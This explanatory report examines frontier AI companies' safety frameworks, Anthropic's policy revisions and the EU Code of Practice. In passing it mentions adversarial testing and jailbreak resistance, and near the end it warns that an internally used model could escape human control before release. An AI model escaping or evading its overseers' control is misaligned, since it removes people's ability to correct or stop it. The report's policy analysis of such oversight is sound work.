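| Google DeepMind | "Weak" | 20% | 20% |
| xAI | 0 out of 5, "very weak" | 18% | 16% |

The other seven scores range from 24% for G42, a technology company from the United Arab Emirates, to 8% for Cohere. The median of all twelve is 18%.

These numbers need some care because two of the study's six authors are the critics themselves, Campos and Papadatos, and the criteria come from a risk management framework that Campos and colleagues had proposed earlier in 2025. A low score therefore mostly means that a company has not promised to do what Campos thinks it should. The study also discloses that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which came third. Two of the project's researchers did the initial scoring and two more checked it. The project did publish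 the quotation and reasoning behind each of the 780 scores, so readers can check them.

Companies also earn points for promises, whether or not they keep them. xAI got credit for committing to share test results, but released its Grok 4 model without the usual report on its tests. SaferAI ranks Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind, whereas AI Lab Watch, a site that rates companies' safety practices more broadly, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%.

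The most useful figure is probably the peer ceiling, which Stelling and colleagues define as the score a company would get if it matched the best score any company got on each criterion. The paper gives this as 54% in one place and 51% in another. Either way, a typical company could roughly triple its score by adopting promises that its competitors have already made, so it is hard to argue that the low scores only reflect impossible standards.

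No company scored above 10% for a process to identify kinds of risk that nobody has thought of yet, a gap Campos complained about in 2023. Meta did better for its plans to look for new risks after release. OpenAI once had a dedicated workstream for finding new categories of risk, but dropped it from its framework. Every company scored below 25% on stating, in terms outsiders could check, how much risk it would accept.

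The 2024 and July 2025 ratings were based on different evidence, although Semafor described them as the same analysis. In 2024 the raters considered everything a company had published, including research papers and reports on individual models. In 2025 they considered only the company's framework. This change lowers the scores of companies that publish a lot of safety research outside their frameworks, as Anthropic and Google DeepMind do. Anthropic's score fell from 2.2 out of 5, equivalent to 44%, to 35%, and Google DeepMind's score also fell. The change in evidence could explain both declines in full, so they don't show that either company got worse.

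Comparing the old and new texts of a framework gives better evidence. Two companies revised theirs while Stelling and colleagues were working, and both weakened some of their promises without a clear explanation. In February 2025 xAI committed to having outsiders test its safeguards, but it had removed that commitment by August. It also replaced a promise to notify law enforcement "immediately" with a statement that it "may" do so. Google DeepMind added a provision that lets it consider how much risk a model adds compared with competitors' models when deciding whether to release it. These revisions went in the opposite direction from what Hubinger hoped, although a company can change its public wording without changing what it does.

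### Anthropic's revisions

Anthropic's policy is the best test of the disagreement, since it is the oldest and Campos and Hubinger were both arguing about it. Anthropic had published nine versions by July 2026, so the policy did not become fixed.

Campos thought the second version, from October 2024, was less specific than the first. Anthropic had replaced tests chosen in advance with a requirement to argue that a model was far enough from a dangerous capability. Anthropic explained in its changelog that fixed tests could miss new dangers or be too cautious, and that the best tests changed too often for its board to approve each one. This is reasonable, and Campos himself wanted companies to bear the burden of proof, but outsiders can more easily see that a model failed a test than judge whether an argument was good enough. Anthropic also extended the time between tests from three months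 to six, because the shorter interval had led to rushed work.

In May 2025, Anthropic applied its ASL-3 safeguards for the first time. That month it also amended a footnote so that the ASL-3 security standard no longer covered sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee who tries to steal a model, and called this a minor revision. Karnofsky, who had joined Anthropic full-time that January to work on the policy, later wrote that stopping such employees would have been unrealistic in the time available. He may well be right, but a company that narrows a standard in the month it first applies it can't expect outsiders to find the standard very reassuring.

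ASL-3 is also the best example of an RSP doing some good. Karnofsky wrote that the policy led many departments to cooperate on blocking requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, and that Anthropic would not have made its models as resistant to jailbreaks without something like it. He is not a neutral source, but he also said he was unsure whether the result was worth the effort.

The largest change came in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its unilateral promise to pause if its protections were not ready in time. Campos had noticed in 2023 that the promise was looser than it sounded, because Anthropic committed to pause scaling "and/or" delay deployment and so might have kept training bigger models internally. In version 3.0, Anthropic separated what it would do by itself from what the whole industry would need to do to keep catastrophic risk low. It wrote of the industry-wide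 measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic argued that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, though it said this had not yet happened. Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gave a more concrete reason. The company's leaders saw a reasonable chance that within two years its models would cross thresholds where the old policy implied a need for protection against state-backed attackers. He saw no plausible way to provide that protection in time without pausing, potentially for years, or restricting the models so severely that the effect would be similar.

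Anthropic gave up the promise just as it was about to become hard to keep. Campos had warned in 2023 that companies in a race would find reasons to keep going, and this is a fairly clear case. Karnofsky replied that a voluntary pause had never been a core goal of RSPs and that Anthropic had always been free to revise its policy. Both claims may be true, but many people had understood the policy as a promise to stop. Karnofsky accepted that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. In Hubinger's defence, he had wanted governments to take over the commitments before companies faced the hardest choices, but Congress had not done so.

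But the new policy is closer to some of Campos's remedies. Anthropic now lists the measures it thinks would be sufficient and admits that it can't guarantee them on its own. It also promises to delay development if necessary when all competitors with similarly capable models can make a strong case that theirs are safe, or when Anthropic has a clear lead. The conditional promise Campos proposed required a reliable enforcement mechanism, whereas Anthropic will decide for itself whether these conditions hold.

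Anthropic also publishes a report every three to six months on the overall risk from its models and whether the benefits justify it. Since April 2026 the trust that advises its board can request an outside review of these reports. The policy has become more candid about risk but less binding, so outsiders can learn more about what Anthropic thinks but have less ability to stop it.

### A year and a half without a catastrophe

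Forecasters Campos consulted put the yearly risk of human extinction from an ASL-3 system as high as 5%. Anthropic has now used ASL-3 safeguards for about a year and a half, and nothing close to extinction has happened, so a reader might conclude that the forecasters were wrong.

It would be a mistake to treat the absence of a catastrophe as strong evidence against the estimate. If the risk is a constant 5% a year, the chance of getting from late May 2025 to early December 2026 without a catastrophe is 0.95 to the power of 1.54, or about 92%. Someone who initially thought a 5% yearly risk and no risk were equally likely should still give the 5% estimate a probability of about 48% after this period. At 5% a year, it would take more than 13 years for a catastrophe to become more likely than not. And because the estimate was about extinction, nobody would have survived to observe the catastrophe.

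It is also unclear whether these models are the kind the forecasters had in mind. In 2023 "ASL-3" described a dangerous model, but since October 2024 Anthropic has used the term for a set of safeguards. Anthropic applied these safeguards because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. Nine months later, Karnofsky wrote that there was still no compelling evidence that the risk was high. This uncertainty is a problem for RSPs, which rely on tests to show when a model has become dangerous. It fits Campos's view that nobody understands these systems well enough to say whether they have crossed a limit, but it doesn't support his 5% figure.

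### What legislators took from the policies

The best evidence for Hubinger's view is that legislators built on the companies' frameworks. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the British research organisation GovAI, says the frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. Hubinger also seems to have been right that there would be more than one chance to legislate. When SaferAI published its first ratings in October 2024, California's governor had just vetoed a bill to regulate AI companies. A year later he signed SB 53. Legislators might have done all this without any RSPs, but the policies don't seem to have prevented regulation.

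The laws may still be weak. Under SB 53, as Stelling and colleagues describe it, large developers must publish a framework and can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of it. This makes voluntary promises enforceable, which is an improvement on 2023, but the company still decides what to promise. If it writes that it "will" hire outside testers and then doesn't, the state may be able to fine it. Writing that it "may" hire them leaves nothing to violate, so a cautious company has a reason to choose that wording. Most of the twelve frameworks already use this sort of language about important decisions such as pausing, and it is unclear what would count as a violation.

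Anthropic uses separate documents to address legal requirements that differ from its RSP. Stelling and colleagues considered the compliance framework it published in December 2025 less comprehensive than the RSP. Some of Anthropic's more ambitious promises may therefore still be voluntary, as they were when Campos wrote his essay.

Hubinger was right that voluntary policies could lead to laws, but the Californian law still lets companies choose their own limits, the weakness that worried Campos most. European officials have gone further with a Code of Practice that sets criteria for what a framework must contain. Campos and his colleagues had tried to influence that code.

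## The authors' views on binding rules in the European Union

Campos did not expect AI companies to adopt ambitious safety policies unless governments intervened. In the October 2023 essay he said he would support putting an "extremely ambitious version" of RSPs into law, but he preferred to start from ordinary risk management. He wanted public policy to make companies "measure the risks, deal with them" and publish both their method and the risk that remains with safeguards in place. Publication matters because most people who would suffer from a catastrophe have no dealings with the company and no other way to learn about the risks it exposes them to.

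None of the newsletter issues that Reletter lists by title is about the European Union's 2024 AI Act. The authors gave their opinions of the Act later and elsewhere.

### The authors' part in the rules

By the time of the essay, Campos had spent about ten months working on AI standards in the European and international standards bodies. He worked alongside risk management experts from fields such as medical devices and cars, and tried to apply the existing AI standards to language models.

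Standards can determine what a European law requires in practice. *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the AI Act as a type of product safety law. Legislators set general duties, and standards bodies write operational rules that help companies meet them. For example, where the Act requires a company to assess its risks, a standard can determine whether the company must quantify them or only describe them in a paragraph.

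Standards also take years to write. The European Policy Centre's *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (2025) explains that the Code of Practice, which the EU published in July 2025, helps companies comply in the meantime. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) names the nine experts who led the drafting of its safety chapter, none of whom is known to have written for the newsletter.

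The newsletter's authors had smaller roles. Martinet, who is very likely its "Charles M", was an independent expert in the drafting process, according to the OECD's profile, *Charles Martinet*. Papadatos sent feedback, as did more than 1,400 others. The Code closely resembles what Campos asked for in 2023, but this is weak evidence that he influenced it, because other dangerous industries already did what he was asking for.

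### What the Act and the Code require

The EU AI Act has separate rules for uses of AI and for general-purpose models. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #59* gives social scoring as an example of a banned use and credit scoring as an example of a restricted "high risk" use. A company that sells credit-scoring software must follow the high-risk rules even if the software is simple. OpenAI has duties as the provider of a general-purpose model, however its customers use it.

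The Act's strictest rules for models apply to those with "systemic risk", which roughly means a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced capabilities. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it, about the scale of GPT-4. When negotiators agreed on the Act in December 2023, Fortune (2023) reported that developers of these models would have to follow cybersecurity rules and submit to adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. *Political agreement on the AI Act*, a summary by the law firm Bird & Bird, also lists duties to assess and reduce risks and to report serious incidents.

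The Code explains how a company can carry out these duties. Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) describes it as a set of legally non-binding guidelines. But a company that refuses to sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does.

The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the text, sets out a cycle of four steps. The company identifies the risks, analyses each one and decides whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds protections and starts again. It must complete the cycle before it puts the model on the European market. It also has to cover four risks whether or not it considers them likely: cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

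The table compares the Code with the six steps that Campos described in 2023.

| Step in standard risk management | What the Code requires | Does it meet the demand? |
|---|---|---|
| Set an acceptable likelihood and severity | The company chooses its own criteria, usually tiers of model capabilities | Mostly not |
| List everything that could go wrong | A structured search, the four compulsory risks and written scenarios | Yes |
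| Estimate each risk and compare it with the limit | An estimate of probability and severity, in numbers or in words | Partly |
| Reduce the risks until they are within the limit | The company may proceed only if it judges the risks acceptable | Yes, by the company's own criteria |
| Monitor the risks | Light tests during development, monitoring after release and access for outside evaluators | Yes |
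| Report to the people who bear the risk | Full reports to the EU's AI Office, and summaries for the public where necessary | Partly |

A company must give the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Officials can use these to check whether the test measured anything sensible. If a model contributes to a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, the company must report it within two days of learning of the model's role. The limit is five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights, and ten days for a death.

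### Thresholds without likelihoods

Under the Code, providers must define risk tiers "in terms of model capabilities". They may add estimates of risk, but they do not have to state their thresholds as likelihoods. In a template for companies that follow the Code, METR suggests treating risk as unacceptable if a model can "autonomously execute cyberattacks" of a certain sophistication. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that each provider decides how much risk is acceptable but must set measurable tiers in advance.

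A company must estimate the probability and severity of each risk separately, but here too it doesn't have to use numbers. The Code's examples of suitable estimates include "moderate", "critical" and a matrix with the entry "probability: unlikely". Campos had complained about Anthropic's use of "unlikely" two years before the Code appeared.

This is a serious gap, but the Code still improves on the situation Campos criticised. A company must explain to the AI Office why its tiers keep the risk acceptable, and include a safety margin for test errors and failed safeguards. In 2023 Campos could only ask Anthropic what it meant by "unlikely", and the company had no duty to reply.

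### The case for the Code

Two days after the final Code came out, Papadatos called it "a massive step in the right direction" in *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025), a guest commentary for AI Frontiers. He wrote that no company's existing framework dealt thoroughly with all four compulsory risks. Anthropic's left out manipulation, and Meta's left out loss of control.

Papadatos was most enthusiastic about risk modelling and risk estimation. In risk modelling, a company traces the steps by which a model could lead to a disaster, which shows what to test and where a safeguard might interrupt those steps. Companies usually just compared test results with capability thresholds. He also liked the requirement to define risk tiers in advance, because a company that waits until a model is ready for release has a strong reason to find the model's capabilities acceptable.

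The following month, Campos (2025) was similarly positive, calling compulsory risk estimates "extremely valuable" in *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk that the nonprofit FAR.AI posted online. As an example of what a company might report, he gave a 1 to 10% chance that somebody would misuse a model to kill more than a thousand people. He said the Code would at first allow ranges and orders of magnitude instead of exact figures. The Code is looser than he said, since it also allows companies to use words alone.

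He also doubted that companies would put their estimates in the public summaries, because the numbers would be bad publicity. He expected governments to see them, but not "we the people", at least in the short term. In 2023 he had asked for residual risk to be public, so by his account the Code only partly met that demand. He didn't expect the rules on acceptable risk to change companies' existing practices much, either.

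Campos most liked that the Code could become stricter. In several places it requires companies to use "state-of-the-art" methods, and he expected the AI Office to update what that meant. If researchers developed a better way to estimate risk, then within 8 to 12 months officials might be asking companies to use it. SaferAI has an interest in this, since it works on risk modelling and risk estimation, the two areas he thought easiest to improve.

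This is rather close to the argument he had rejected from Hubinger, who hoped that weak commitments would improve over time. But a regulator can now insist on improvement, whereas a company improves its RSP only if it wants to. That is an advantage only if the AI Office uses its power, and in August 2025 nobody knew whether it would.

Campos had some evidence that companies take law more seriously than promises. Company representatives had told him that the Code was a much higher priority for them than voluntary commitments such as those made in Seoul. He also said that companies had set up addresses for reporting vulnerabilities after their 2023 promises to the White House, but that when somebody tested the addresses, almost none of the companies fixed the problems. Both stories are second-hand, but they fit his explanation that companies don't hate safety but have other priorities.

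He did not expect the Code to do much about the worst companies, which would "do the minimum", and thought the EU alone would struggle to change them. He was more hopeful that the Code would improve the industry's best practice. Its security rules, for instance, call for companies to plan for insider threats, and Anthropic had narrowed the range of insider threats covered by its own ASL-3 standard that May.

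### Complaints from both sides

Opposition to rules for general-purpose models began before the EU's AI Act was final. In November 2023 Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament who later chaired one of the Code's working groups, described France and Germany's sudden resistance to covering such models at all. By July 2025 the American government had objected to the Code, and 46 chief executives had asked for a two-year pause in the obligations, according to AI Frontiers. *How to Comply With the EU’s AI Act* reports that Meta refused to sign and said Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI said they would follow the Code.

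The chairs and vice-chairs took one version of this complaint seriously. They had written the safety chapter for about 5 to 15 providers, but warned that hundreds of models could pass the 10²⁵ threshold within a few years. Rules that suit Google could be far too heavy for a small company whose model is well behind the frontier. The chairs asked the Commission to narrow the rules, and Campos said they had publicly suggested a threshold ten times higher. A higher threshold would reduce the burden without weakening the duties of the companies that Campos and Papadatos worry about most.

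Papadatos himself mostly criticized what was missing. He wanted future regulators to set explicit limits on acceptable risk, as aviation regulators do, though he accepted that this would be hard while AI risk management was so immature. He also doubted that the fines would deter anyone. The maximum is 3% of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with €10 billion in revenue would therefore risk at most €300 million, which may not seem like much if it already spends far more than it earns.

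The most worrying gap he identified concerns models that companies use only internally. The Act covers models on the EU market, so a developer could use a more dangerous model for its own research without following the Code. If a model escapes human control, it could easily do so before anyone sells it.

In spring 2026 Anthropic held its Mythos model back from general release because of its hacking abilities. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #101*, from the Future of Life Institute, reports that Anthropic, which has signed the EU's Code of Practice, briefed the European Commission on the risks. It also summarises an article in which Jimmy Farrell of the policy group Pour Demain argued that the AI Office had a legal basis for some oversight if Anthropic planned to deploy Mythos in the EU. Britain's AI Security Institute, which had no comparable law behind it, published its tests of the model within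 six days.

That comparison supports another of the chairs' complaints, that the AI Office needed many more technical experts. They wanted its safety unit to grow to 100 people and recommended British recruiting methods, including higher pay and trips to California to find candidates. They also asked for a secure channel for whistleblowers. Campos said whistleblower protection had been in three of the four drafts of the Code, and he guessed that a large company had got it removed from the last. The final text mentions not retaliating against whistleblowers, but only as one sign of a healthy risk culture.

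### Enforcement in late 2026

The duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025. Campos told his audience that enforcement for new models had in principle started then too, but Hill (2025), in *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, reported that the AI Office could not enforce the duties for another year. Developers of models released before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

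During that first year, European politicians argued about a package to simplify the Act. Friedrich Merz, the German chancellor, called the rules a "corset" on industrial AI, while his Social Democratic coalition partners opposed the cuts he wanted. The dispute was mainly about machinery and medical devices, which fall under the high-risk rules.

The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, gave the package final approval on 29 June 2026. According to *AI View* (2026), a bulletin from the law firm Simmons & Simmons, the high-risk rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as machinery. None of the delays the bulletin lists applies to the safety duties for general-purpose models. The package also clarified the AI Office's authority over systems whose developer made the underlying model. The European Commission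 had proposed to centralise this supervision.

The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #103* still gave 2 August 2026 as the start date for the AI Office's new enforcement powers. On that timetable, the office had held them for four months by early December, which is too short a time to judge Campos's prediction about Meta. In August 2025 he thought the office might fine the company 3 or 4% of its worldwide revenue within a year to a year and a half, or by about February 2027.
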